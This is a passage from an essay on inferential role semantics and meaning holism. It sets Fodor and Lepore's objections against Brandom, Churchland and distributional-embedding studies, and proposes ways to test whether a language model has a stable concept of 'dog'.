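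Negation shows how both can be true. On Brandom's theory, a claim is incompatible with "Rex is not a mammal" if it entails "Rex is a mammal". Since "dog" excludes everything that "mammal" excludes, including "reptile", it entails "mammal" and so is incompatible with "not a mammal". If "dog" no longer excluded "reptile", but "mammal" excluded the same things as before, then "dog" would not entail "mammal", and a dog could be "not a mammal". The role of "not a mammal" would have changed even though what "mammal" excludes had not. Working out the role of the negated sentence therefore requires knowing about other simple sentences, such as "Rex is a dog", but never about more complex ones.

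If this works, a language can be non-compositional and still have an unlimited number of sentences whose roles follow from a limited base. That weakens the claim that only compositionality could explain how people understand new sentences. But the recursion covers only logical words. It shows how to get from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is not a dog", but not how to get from "ripe" and "Macintosh" to "red".

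Fodor and Lepore's 2007 answer concentrates on ordinary phrases and does not discuss the recursion. Brandom had said that people may have to investigate the world to find out what follows from a new claim. Fodor and Lepore reply that people investigate the world to find out whether apples are red, but any English speaker already knows what "Apples are red" means. Brandom also suggested that a word's meaning might depend on a few other words instead of the whole language. Fodor and Lepore say that every version of this view they know of uses analyticity to decide which inferences fix the word's meaning. Boghossian's distinction suggests that analyticity is not the only possible basis, but neither he nor Brandom supplies another that would pick out a small group of inferences.

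Whether inferential roles combine is still disputed. In *Do inferential roles compose?*, McCullagh uses Brandom's idea of swapping words to argue that a role theory can account for Fodor and Lepore's examples and still satisfy the strong form of compositionality they demand.

### Keeping a core without a definition

Georges Rey has suggested that a word's constitutive core is whatever explains the rest of its use. For example, people say "dog" when they see paw prints, but only because they think a dog made them. If they learned that a prankster was making the prints with a stamp, they would stop saying it, but they would still call the animals "dogs". So the use of the word for prints depends on its use for the animals, not the other way round.

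Bradley Rives argues that a core does not require definitions. It could consist of rules attached to a word, such as one for inferring "animal" from "dog", even if "dog" has no hidden parts. This would answer Fodor and Lepore's complaint about treating "animal" as a part of "cow". But a theorist would still have to explain why there is a rule for "animal" and not for "barks". Rey's suggestion could provide a reason, if one can find out which uses of a word depend on which.

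### Asking a model to suppose that dogs are robots

These ideas suggest a way to look for a core in a language model. A tester asks the model to suppose that something it believes about dogs is false, and then checks whether it still applies the word "dog". She might use two suppositions:

- It turns out that dogs make bad pets.
- It turns out that all the things people have ever called dogs are robots, and always were.

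After each supposition, she asks the model whether Rex, whom everyone has always called a dog, is a dog. If "animal" and "mammal" are part of the core and "good pet" is not, the model should still call Rex a dog after the first supposition but not after the second.

The prompt should make clear that the robots are the same things people have been calling dogs all along. If the prompt were only "Suppose dogs were robots", a model might answer as if machines had replaced the dogs. It would then be reasonable for the model to answer that the machines are not dogs, whatever its core for "dog" contains.

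The tester should also ask whether Rex is a mammal, to see what the model has done with the supposition. There are four possible results for the robots:

| Is Rex a dog? | Is Rex a mammal? | What the model has probably done |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Kept the inference from "dog" to "mammal" and withdrawn the word |
| Yes | No | Kept the word and given up the inference |
| Yes | Yes | Ignored the supposition |
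| No | Yes | Misunderstood the question |

If the model answers "yes" and then "no", it probably doesn't require the inference to "mammal" in order to apply "dog". Many people might answer the same way. Hilary Putnam imagined that cats turn out to be robots, and thought we should then say that cats exist but are not animals. However, continuing to apply a word is not the same as keeping its meaning. Block could say that the role of "dog" has changed while its reference has stayed the same. A strict holist would say that the meaning changes even when the model supposes that dogs are bad pets.

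If the model answers "no" to both questions, the inference to "mammal" behaves as a constitutive inference should. But the inference may only reflect a belief that the model holds very firmly. Boghossian discusses a remark of Quine's that explains why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose someone says "Rex is old and Rex is tired" but denies that Rex is old. We would conclude that she does not mean and by "and". Quine thought we would conclude this because the inference is so obvious, not because meaning alone makes it good. When someone rejects something obvious, she is usually more likely to be using a word in a new way than to believe something absurd.

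The same can happen with plain facts. Nobody thinks being larger than an ant is part of the meaning of "dog". Yet if a stranger said her dogs were all smaller than ants, most people would assume she was using the word for something else. Boghossian concludes that obviousness could make some ordinary factual beliefs constitutive of meaning. A theorist who accepts this can count those beliefs as part of the core, but one who wants to keep meaning separate from firm belief needs a test that distinguishes the two.

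### Separating meaning from firm belief

The tester could compare inferences that are obvious but not definitional with inferences that are definitional but less familiar. A gelding is a castrated male horse. This is a matter of definition, but people mention it much less often than they mention the size of dogs. So she could add two more suppositions:

- It turns out that dogs have always been smaller than ants, and that a trick of the light makes them look bigger.
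- It turns out that the horses people call geldings have never been castrated.

If a model withdraws "gelding" but keeps "dog", it is responding to the definition. If it keeps "gelding" and withdraws "dog", it is responding to how firmly it holds each belief. If it withdraws both words, the test doesn't separate the two explanations, and the researcher needs better test items.

Invented words would give the tester more control. She could tell a model once that a "blick" is a dog trained to herd sheep, then describe twenty blicks, all of them brown. Then she would ask about a white dog trained to herd sheep and a brown dog that has never seen a sheep. She knows which inference is constitutive because she stipulated it. If the model calls the white dog a blick but not the brown one, the test can pick out the constitutive inference even when another belief has been repeated far more often. If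 it does the reverse, she should not trust the test on "dog", where nobody knows the answer in advance. The current models that follow redefinitions of familiar words almost perfectly should be able to classify both dogs correctly, so a failure would be informative.

Even a good result with invented words might not carry over to ordinary ones. The prompt defines "blick", whereas the model learned "dog" from a vast number of sentences, most of which do not define anything. Its training data may also include philosophers' discussions of robot cats, so its answers about robot dogs could reflect those discussions more than its own use of "dog". Less familiar suppositions would help, such as that dogs are a kind of fungus or that they grow from seeds.

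The results are also likely to come in degrees. Over 100 runs of each case, a model might withdraw "dog" twice when dogs are bad pets, 30 times when they lay eggs, 60 times when they are reptiles and 90 times when they are robots. The tester could set a cutoff at 50, but the results wouldn't justify choosing 50 over 40 or 70. A large gap between the counts would be better evidence of a core, especially if it appeared in the same place for many wordings.

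Rey's suggestion leads to a different version of the test, which looks at how inferences depend on one another. The tester asks the model to suppose that dogs are not animals and checks whether it still infers that they need food. She then asks it to suppose that dogs do not need food and checks whether it still infers that they are animals. If giving up "animal" makes the model give up "needs food", but not the reverse, then "animal" is closer to the core. With this version, she does not have to decide how much resistance is enough. But the order of dependence may come from biology instead of meaning. Dogs need food because they are animals, and a model that understands this would show the same pattern even if neither inference were part of what "dog" means.

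## Comparing roles by similarity instead of identity

A role theorist who cannot identify which inferences fix the meaning of "dog" can count all of them and require only that two people's roles for the word be similar, rather than identical. Suppose Ann thinks dogs like cheese and Ben does not. A strict holist would say they mean different things by "dog" because their roles for the word differ. But almost all their other inferences about dogs match, and that may be enough for them to understand each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Harman, Block and Brandom among the defenders of versions of this view.

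The reply would make the instability objection much less serious. If a woman stops believing that golden retrievers make good guard dogs, she now rejects a claim very similar to the one she used to accept, which is close to what people mean by changing one's mind. The reply would also suit testers, who cannot show that two whole roles are identical but can measure how much they overlap.

### Which inferences count as shared

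Ann and Ben both infer "Rex is a mammal" from "Rex is a dog", but they share this inference only if they mean the same thing by "mammal". A holist cannot say that they do, because Ann and Ben surely disagree about some mammal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore's main objection is that similarity of roles presupposes the sameness of meaning it was supposed to replace. The holist could say that "mammal" means nearly the same to both, but she would have to explain this by other inferences they share, such as the one from "mammal" to "animal", and the same question arises about "animal".

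Some roles are also not very similar by any measure. A person who has never been to Omaha may know little more than that it is a city in Nebraska, while someone who grew up there has thousands of beliefs about it. The two can still talk about Omaha without difficulty.

The philosopher Eric Lormand tried to avoid these problems by giving each concept many meanings. He imagines two brothers, Larry and Moe. Larry has several rough tests for whether something is a bird, including whether it is a feathered flying animal and whether Mommy calls it "a bird". Moe has only the test about Mommy. Lormand treats each test as a separate meaning, so the brothers share one meaning of "bird" and can agree or disagree about whether something is a bird in that sense.

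Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, reply that one person's concept can share more of these meanings with a different concept in another person than with that person's version of the same concept. Suppose Larry wrongly believes that birds croak and that his and Moe's friend Susie is afraid of birds, while Moe correctly believes that frogs croak and that Susie is afraid of frogs. Larry's "bird" may then have more in common with Moe's "frog" than with Moe's "bird".

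Margolis and Laurence also object that the tests themselves consist of concepts. If Larry learns something new about feathers, the meaning of "feathered flying animal" changes, and so does the meaning of "bird". For a holist, the change spreads to "animal", "human" and "Mommy", and so to the test the brothers shared. Lormand could exempt some concepts from holism, but Margolis and Laurence point out that all the stability would then come from the exempt ones.

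### What similar meanings could explain

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also ask what a theorist could do with a notion of similar meaning if she had one. A theory of meaning should explain when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it does not make the sentence true. A theory on which "dead" applied to everything similar to being dead would wrongly count the sentence as true in that case.

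A theory of meaning should also help explain what people do. Unlike identical things, similar things can differ in a respect that an explanation may depend on. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look very much like the same landscape without one, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone standing there.

The argument about Nixon is weaker, because a holist can say that "dead" has exact truth conditions for each speaker and use similarity only to compare speakers. The argument about the tiger is harder to answer. If Ann's role for "dog" differs from Ben's only because she infers "dangerous" from it, the two roles are very similar, but she will cross the road to avoid a dog and he will not. A psychologist who wants to predict their behaviour has to know which inferences differ as well as how many.

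As Grindrod and colleagues explain, Brandom thinks people communicate by keeping track of what each speaker has committed herself to, which does not require them to mean the same or similar things by their words. If Ann says that Rex is a dog, Ben can work out what follows given her other beliefs, and separately what follows given his own. Fodor and Lepore reply that this account still needs a clear account of similar meanings, which Brandom does not provide.

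### Concepts as regions in a space

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who drew on research into neural networks, thought geometry could explain what makes concepts similar. A network represents each thing it perceives as a pattern of activity in its units. If we treat each unit's activity as a coordinate, the pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. On Churchland's view, a concept is a dense region of this space (*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, Blog of the APA, 2026). Two concepts are similar if their regions are close together.

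One of Churchland's examples is a space for faces, with dimensions for features such as the width of the nose. Fodor and Lepore point out that which faces are close together in this space depends on the choice of dimensions. If the weight of the face's owner replaced the width of the nose, the distances would change and no longer predict which faces look alike. They add that Churchland needs a reason to place apples in a space of colours instead of red in a space of fruits.

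The dimensions also need meanings. If "dog" gets its meaning from its position on a dimension for furriness, something else must make that dimension stand for furriness. Churchland answers that a causal link between furry things and the network does this. Fodor and Lepore ask why a causal link between dogs and the network could not give "dog" its meaning directly, without any space of dimensions.

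Their last objection is that two people's spaces may not have the same dimensions. Suppose one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and the geometry alone does not determine how much this matters. This is the old problem of deciding which beliefs belong to a concept, restated in terms of dimensions.

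### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions. They show the same items to two networks, measure the distance between every pair of items in each network's space, and correlate the two sets of distances. With m items, each set has m(m − 1)/2 distances, so four animals give six. The correlation is higher if a golden retriever is close to a poodle and far from a lizard in both spaces, even if one space has three dimensions and the other has ten.

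They tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four forms, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the senses of different species. Three forms encoded readings of the light at various wavelengths, and the fourth numbered the samples in order. Networks that received the same form had correlations above 0.87 in the first experiment. Those that received different encodings of the light readings had correlations above 0.8.

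Some of that agreement was already in the inputs, since two of the light encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten internal units had an average correlation of about 0.93 when they received the same form of input. But the correlation was only about 0.3 between networks that received light readings and networks that received numbered samples. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they trained the networks less. Still, the result suggests that networks can learn the same categories but arrange the samples quite differently.

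Churchland called the method "a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore's challenge". Fodor and Lepore replied that it shows only how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, since the dimensions of these spaces are neurons. Churchland would still have to show that similar brain states have similar meanings.

They also describe two people whose concepts match on every dimension they share. Both place rocks at the same point on scales for hardness, colour and weight. But one of them also has a scale for how alive things are, and she thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Her concept of a rock hardly seems similar to the other person's. This is a good objection to comparing only the dimensions that two spaces share. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell, because a lively rock would be closer to a turtle in her space and further from a brick, assuming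 she thinks bricks are lifeless, and a comparison of all the distances could detect that.

The method avoids the circularity because it pairs points by what caused them. If the same colour sample produced two points, researchers can pair them without knowing what either means. For words, they can use spelling, as testers usually do. Spelling can mislead, since "biscuit" refers to different foods in Britain and the United States, but a word's similarities to other words provide a check. If someone used "dog" for lizards, her "dog" would be close to her "snake" and far from her "wolf", so it would match other people's "lizard" better than their "dog".

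### Adding Hemingway to Stein

Grindrod and colleagues apply the same idea to words. They start from a table that counts how often each word occurs near other words. This is their simplified example:

| Nearby word | Times near "dog" | Times near "cat" | Times near "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

Each column of numbers gives a word's coordinates. Cosine similarity is a common measure of how close two words are. For counts like these, it runs from 0, when the two words appear with none of the same words, to 1, when they appear with the same words in the same proportions. In this table it is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

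Grindrod and colleagues use counts as dimensions, so they do not have to explain what gives the dimensions their meanings. They still have to decide how many dimensions to use, since two words that are close in one space may be far apart in a space with one more dimension. They propose testing which number works best. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but the best number may depend on what the model is for.

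To see how much new text changes a word's neighbours, they first built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but uses only about 5,300 different words. For each word, they counted the words that appeared within ten places on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and rebuilt the model.

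Every similarity score for "know" changed slightly. Its similarity to "understand", for example, went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. A strict holist would call this absolute change a change of meaning. But the nine nearest neighbours of "know" stayed the same, in the same order. The neighbours of "glass" changed completely. In Stein's novel they included "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade", and after the addition of Hemingway's story, which takes place in a café, they included "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

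They then did something similar on a larger scale with Word2vec, a program that places words in a space by training a small neural network to predict a missing word from the words around it. They trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles (about 143 million words) and a second on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (about 21 million more words).

| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours that stayed |
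|---|---|---|---|
| "know" | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| "glass" | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| "can" | Very common | Very common | 10 of 10, with two changing places |
| "atomism" | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

Grindrod and colleagues conclude from these results that frequent and consistent use makes a word more stable. They consider the remaining instability useful, because a model of meaning should reflect that "glass" has come to be mostly about drinking.

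The results for Stein and Hemingway are a clear illustration but a weak test. Hemingway's story contributes 0.2% of the uses of "know" and 71% of the uses of "glass". When a word's position depends directly on counts, the story is almost certain to move "glass" and leave "know" nearly where it was.

Nearly 99% of the uses of "atomism" in the combined text come from the encyclopedia, yet the word kept seven of its ten nearest neighbours, including "hermeneutics" and "aristotelian". Grindrod and colleagues suggest that even a rare word has a fairly fixed place because many other words fix the places of its neighbours. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so its results vary somewhat between runs, even on the same text. Grindrod and colleagues mention this but do not report how much the neighbours change when no text is added. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the other three neighbours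 changed because of the encyclopedia or by chance.

### Why closeness is not inference

Words that exclude each other often appear in similar contexts. People write "hot" and "cold" in the same kinds of sentences about weather, food and baths, so the two words are close together in most such spaces, although nothing can be both at once. In the small table above, "cat" is about ten times as similar to "dog" as to "bird", yet "Rex is a cat" excludes "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is a bird" equally. Even in the Stein model, the second-nearest neighbour of "know" is "it", ahead of "see" and "think".

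Distance is also symmetric, whereas being a golden retriever entails being a dog but not the reverse. So a list of distances cannot be a list of entailments. A speaker could even come to think that dogs are reptiles without changing which words she uses near "dog".

Grindrod and colleagues defend a theory on which a word's meaning depends on the words it appears with, and their results help that theory against the instability objection. They do not claim to have measured inferential roles, and their results help an inferential role theorist only by analogy. The results show that a system in which every word depends on the others can change slightly everywhere and still keep most of its structure. They do not show whether the inferences people or models accept behave in the same way.

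### Shared geometry in larger models

Word2vec gives "dog" the same position in every sentence, but a modern language model computes a new internal state for it in each context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how these states move. They tested 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For about 1,000 words, they compared each model's state after a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: dog", with its state after prompts about categories, perception, situations, feelings and general knowledge. The difference between the two states is the word's displacement.

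Context moved different words in different ways, and the most common direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Still, words with many close neighbours tended to move less, and words for concrete things tended to move in directions closer to the average. These correlations were fairly weak, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

The pattern was also similar across models. To predict how "dog" would move in a Llama model, Hu and colleagues found the words that moved most like "dog" in a Qwen model. They then averaged those words' movements in the Llama model, giving the most similar words the most weight. The predictions were better than chance, while those made with shuffled weights had almost no success. The arrangement of the words within each context was also similar across models.

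Hu and colleagues conclude that a concept can be both stable and flexible, because its representation changes with context while the relations among these representations stay consistent. This idea is attractive to holists because it places stability in the relations rather than in any single representation.

However, the comparisons were between models, so they don't show whether a concept's relations are stable across contexts. Two models might both place "dog" near "wolf" after a prompt about categories and near "sofa" after a prompt about typical situations. They would agree in each context, even though the relations of "dog" had changed. A test of stability would compare one model's arrangements across contexts.

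The study also measured internal states and did not ask the models to accept or reject any inferences. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers who compare brains with artificial networks by the similarity of their representations can draw the wrong conclusions about how the systems work. The same caution applies to language models, because Usama and Chang found that similar encoding does not guarantee similar answers.

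A tester could look for a link between geometry and inference in two ways. She could use a model's internal states to predict which inferences it accepts. Her measure would need a direction, since the model should be predicted to infer "dog" from "golden retriever" but not the reverse, and she should test it on words she did not use to develop it. Or she could move the internal state for "dog" closer to the one for "lizard" and check whether the model begins to accept "Rex is cold-blooded" while its answers about other animals stay the same. Xu and colleagues made such changes in their study of naming things from descriptions. If both tests succeeded for many words, similar geometry would be good evidence of similar roles.

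### Matching inferences by what their words refer to

Block's division of meaning into two factors gives another sense in which Ann and Ben can share an inference. Philosophers call the role inside the head narrow content and the relation to things outside it wide content. Ann's "mammal" and Ben's "mammal" may have different roles, but both refer to mammals. So they share the inference from "dog" to "mammal" in that both infer a claim about mammals from a claim about dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a holist can then call their narrow contents similar because most of their inferences match in this way. This would work even for an English speaker and a German speaker, whose words are spelled differently.

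The drawback is that the matching depends on reference, so the stability comes from the part of the theory that is not holistic. Margolis and Laurence make this point about two-factor theories in general. Fodor and Lepore also ask what connects the two factors, role and reference. If they are independent, a word could have the whole role of "water" and refer to the number four. A theorist could answer that the role helps to determine what the word refers to, but would then have to explain how.

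Matching by reference also ignores some differences that roles were supposed to capture. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, so matching by reference would count inferences to "The Morning Star is bright" and "The Evening Star is bright" as the same. To use this method on a language model, a tester would first need a reason to think that the model's word "mammal" refers to mammals.

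### Comparing only what matters in a context

Akeel Bilgrami holds that only some of a speaker's beliefs matter to what they mean in a given conversation, which makes similarity easier to find. If someone asks which state Omaha is in, a visitor and a native need only a few beliefs about the city, and those probably match.

The view has trouble with conversations in which people learn something. Suppose Ann tells Ben that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, which he did not know. This belief is relevant because they are talking about it, so "dog" seems to mean something different to each of them until he accepts it. Bilgrami avoids this problem by counting only beliefs that both speakers already share. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such meanings are less useful for explaining behaviour. Ann's belief explains why she takes the chocolate away from the dog and Ben does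 not, but Bilgrami excludes that belief from the meaning of "dog" in their conversation.

Shared mistakes are also a problem. If two people both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and this is relevant to their conversation, the belief becomes part of what they mean by "sugar". Their claim that all sugar comes from sugarcane would then have to be true, even though some sugar comes from beets.

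The encyclopedia suggests using context to support the appeal to similarity, not to replace it. Two people's beliefs that are relevant in a given context do not have to be identical, but they are more likely to be similar than their beliefs as a whole. Context can also help a tester choose which inferences to compare. A model that answers questions about pet care and a model that sorts fossils both need a concept of a dog, but the tester has little reason to compare them on the same inferences.

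### Reporting the overlap between two roles

To measure overlap, a tester can list possible inferences from, to and against "dog", ask the model about them in two settings and count the matching answers. Her list matters as much as Churchland's dimensions do. If she adds fifty questions about breeds, the score may fall even though neither role has changed. She should therefore choose the list before she sees any answers and publish it with the score.

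She also has to decide whether to count conclusions that both models reject. Suppose she tests 1,000 conclusions that someone might draw from "Rex is a dog", most of them absurd, such as "Rex is a building". Two models accept 50 conclusions each, 25 of them in common. They disagree about 50 conclusions, so their answers match on 95% of the list. Yet of the 75 conclusions that at least one model accepts, both accept only a third. The 95% figure is high mainly because both models reject the absurd conclusions.

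An overlap score means little without something to compare it with. Suppose the tester uses 200 sensible questions about dogs and gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Comparison | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| One model, asked the same questions twice | 97% |
| The same model, before and after a long conversation about lizards | 96% |
| The same model, before and after retraining | 88% |
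| Two people, on average | 90% |

The first row is a retest baseline, which measures how often answers change by chance. The conversation about lizards changed only two more answers than asking again did, so it gives no evidence that the role of "dog" changed. Retraining changed 18 more, which is probably a real difference. The tester should repeat each comparison several times to see how much the scores vary. Grindrod and colleagues could have used the same kind of baseline for "atomism" by running Word2vec several times on the Wikipedia articles alone.

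The human baseline shows whether the two versions of the model differ more than people who understand each other do. Here they differ slightly more. But the people might disagree about whether dogs like cheese, while the two versions disagree about whether dogs are mammals, so the tester should also report which answers changed.

None of these figures shows how much overlap is enough for two speakers to share a meaning. Grindrod and colleagues give two possible answers. One is that successful communication is a matter of degree, and people notice a failure only when it causes trouble. For example, a guest says he likes peas, and his host serves marrowfat peas, which the guest dislikes. They had always understood "peas" slightly differently, but it had never mattered before. The other answer is that researchers could find the minimum overlap by observing when people complain that they have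 been misunderstood.

Either way, the limit depends on what the speakers are trying to do. A person chatting with a model about her golden retriever may not care if it has odd views about the evolution of mammals. A vet who uses a model to check what dogs can safely eat could also accept many such views, but not an inference from "dog" to "can safely eat chocolate", even if that were the only one of the 200 answers that differed from her own. She would reject that model despite its score of 99.5%, but might accept one that scored 90% if all the differences were about evolution.

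## Whether a pattern of inferences is enough for meaning

Suppose a tester finds that a model infers "dog" from "golden retriever" and "mammal" from "dog", never accepts "reptile" alongside them, and gives the same answers across wordings, tasks and long conversations about lizards. A role theorist could say she has found what "dog" means to the model. Fodor would say she has found, at most, what the model believes about dogs. A follower of Brandom might say she has found only a regular pattern of behaviour.

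AI researchers are also divided. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. If they are right, better test results alone will not settle these disputes.

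### Meaning without reference

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that models probably already have much of what gives human words their meaning. The paper responds to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. The octopus might use "coconut" in all the right places, but it would not know what to look for if it had to find one. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone cannot give a model meanings, because it does not connect words to things.

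Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which could not refer to anything. Even "postage stamp" covers far more than the stamps anyone has seen, since a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. People can make sense of such stamps because they know that people buy stamps to have letters delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

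Text contains much evidence about these connections. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. People's concepts produced the text, just as gravity produced the movements.

They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. The word "water" had a meaning before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched it. Similarly, a model that has never received an image of a dog could have part of the meaning of "dog" and acquire more later.

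Piantadosi and Hill hold that a role consists of relations among a system's internal states, so we can't determine a model's meanings from its training data or its design. A probe's results are also only indirect evidence of these relations, because different internal arrangements could produce the same answers. For example, a program that stored a separate answer to every question in the probe would pass, even though nothing in it would connect "dog" to "mammal".

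Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they must predict the rest some other way. But a model could still have memorised a sentence as common as "A golden retriever is a mammal", so a tester would get better evidence by inventing a breed. If she tells the model that a "torvel" is a breed of dog and it infers that torvels feed their young on milk, it cannot have memorised that answer.

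### Whether a structure can interpret itself

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply directly to Piantadosi and Hill. They argue that a structure of roles does not determine what the structure is about. Their example is an AND gate, an electronic component whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if a high voltage stands for "false", because the output is then true whenever at least one input is. In an ordinary electrical panel, the voltages may not stand for anything. They conclude that a model that follows the rules for "and" means "and" by the word only if the sentences the word joins already have meanings.

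The same problem arises for "dog". "Armchair", "chair", "furniture" and "vehicle" stand in the same relations to one another as "golden retriever", "dog", "mammal" and "reptile". A role theorist can answer that a larger pattern would fit fewer interpretations, since "dog" is also connected to barking, leads and vets, and "chair" is not. But these connections only link "dog" to more words. Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would probably have the same weights as one trained on English.

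Piantadosi and Hill could accept this and say that the two models have the same roles but lack the part of meaning that is reference. But they also say that a thinker with the right relations between concepts can determine what a word refers to. That claim is hard to maintain if the same relations fit two languages about different things.

Hattangadi and Schoubye think that speakers' intentions determine what words mean in a way that structure cannot. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a model has no such intentions, so nothing settles what its words mean, and that readers merely treat its output as if a competent speaker had written it.

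A role theorist could point out that a model's internal state for "bat" varies with the context, and that the model's next sentence will usually be about wings or cricket, much as a person's would be. She could also ask what makes an intention about animals rather than cricket bats. If the answer is more inferences, the same problem arises for intentions as for words. If the answer is a link to the world, inferences are not enough for meaning, as Fodor thought.

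### Fodor's atomism and the problem of error

According to Fodor (2004), anyone who can think about dogs as dogs has the concept dog. He did not think that having a concept requires knowing anything in particular. *The Concept Concept*, a review of his book *Concepts*, adds that on his theory most concepts have no internal structure. On this view, a lawlike link between dogs and a symbol in the mind is enough to make that symbol the concept dog, without any inferences. Someone who inferred "reptile" from "dog" could therefore have the concept but be wrong about dogs.

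If Fodor is right, a stable pattern of answers shows that a model has stable beliefs about dogs, but only if its word "dog" refers to dogs, which the pattern alone cannot establish.

The theory that a word means whatever reliably causes a speaker to say it has trouble distinguishing errors from correct uses. Suppose dogs make a speaker say "dog", and so do coyotes at dusk. On this theory, her word means "dog or coyote", so she is right even when she calls a coyote a dog. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

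Fodor first published his solution in 1987, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On his account, coyotes make the speaker say "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped having this effect on her, coyotes would stop too. But if she learned to recognise coyotes, dogs would still make her say "dog". Because the dependence runs only one way, the word means dog.

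The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that neither this solution nor its rivals have convincingly kept errors out of a word's meaning. Some critics argue that any adequate solution would have to depend on the speaker's other beliefs. For instance, she would withdraw the word "dog" after a closer look only because she believes that dogs and coyotes differ. A theory that relies on such beliefs is no longer atomist.

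Even a correct use of a word can be caused by something the word doesn't refer to. The question "What kind of animal is Fido?" can make someone think "dog" when no dog is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that this person has made no mistake, but that a causal theory still has to explain why the question is not part of what "dog" means.

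Only text, such as that question or "A golden retriever is a", can make a text-only model produce "dog". Even if the text has this effect only because dogs once led people to write "dog", the model is linked to dogs only through those writers. A model that also accepts images is a better candidate, since photographs of dogs can make it produce the word.

Fodor rejected holism partly to protect psychological explanation. But Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, objects that Fodor's own theory leaves the content of thoughts without the causal role it should have. For example, if a woman runs away from a dog, the explanation seems to include her inference from "dog" to "dangerous", which Fodor excludes from the content of her concept.

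### Borrowing reference from other speakers

On other word-to-world theories, what a word refers to depends on how it entered the language. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen use this idea to argue that models' words can refer. In their example, as Hattangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Gödel. Her only belief about Peano is false, but when she repeats it, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. A model might refer to dogs in the same way, by learning "dog" from people who use the word for dogs.

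The example is awkward for role theorists, because Lucy refers to Peano even though the only inference she would make about him is wrong. If models' words work the same way, a model could fail every test item about dogs and still refer to dogs.

Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who helped develop this account of names, said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention could amount to little more than being part of a linguistic community, and that nobody has clearly shown that models lack it.

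According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of this kind also have to rely on some inferences to explain how a word first gets its meaning. Someone who pointed at a golden retriever and introduced the word "dog" could have been naming golden retrievers, dogs or mammals. To settle which, the theory has to appeal to the speaker's beliefs about the sort of thing she was naming.

### Søgaard: both inference and reference

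Søgaard argues that language models have both inferential and referential meaning. A model has to know that cars are vehicles to know that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. He calls a broad network of such relations a world model, and thinks that having one is what it takes to have inferential meaning. The network must cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, just as an English-German dictionary must contain more than two word pairs. So a probe of four words about dogs could not show that a language model has a world model. Søgaard admits that there is no principled cutoff for how much the network must cover.

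Søgaard thinks reference comes partly from inside the model. Programs can match the words of two languages without a dictionary by comparing how each language's words are arranged in a space. They can also match a language model's space to that of a program that processes images. He argues that such matching would be impossible if models had learned only inferences.

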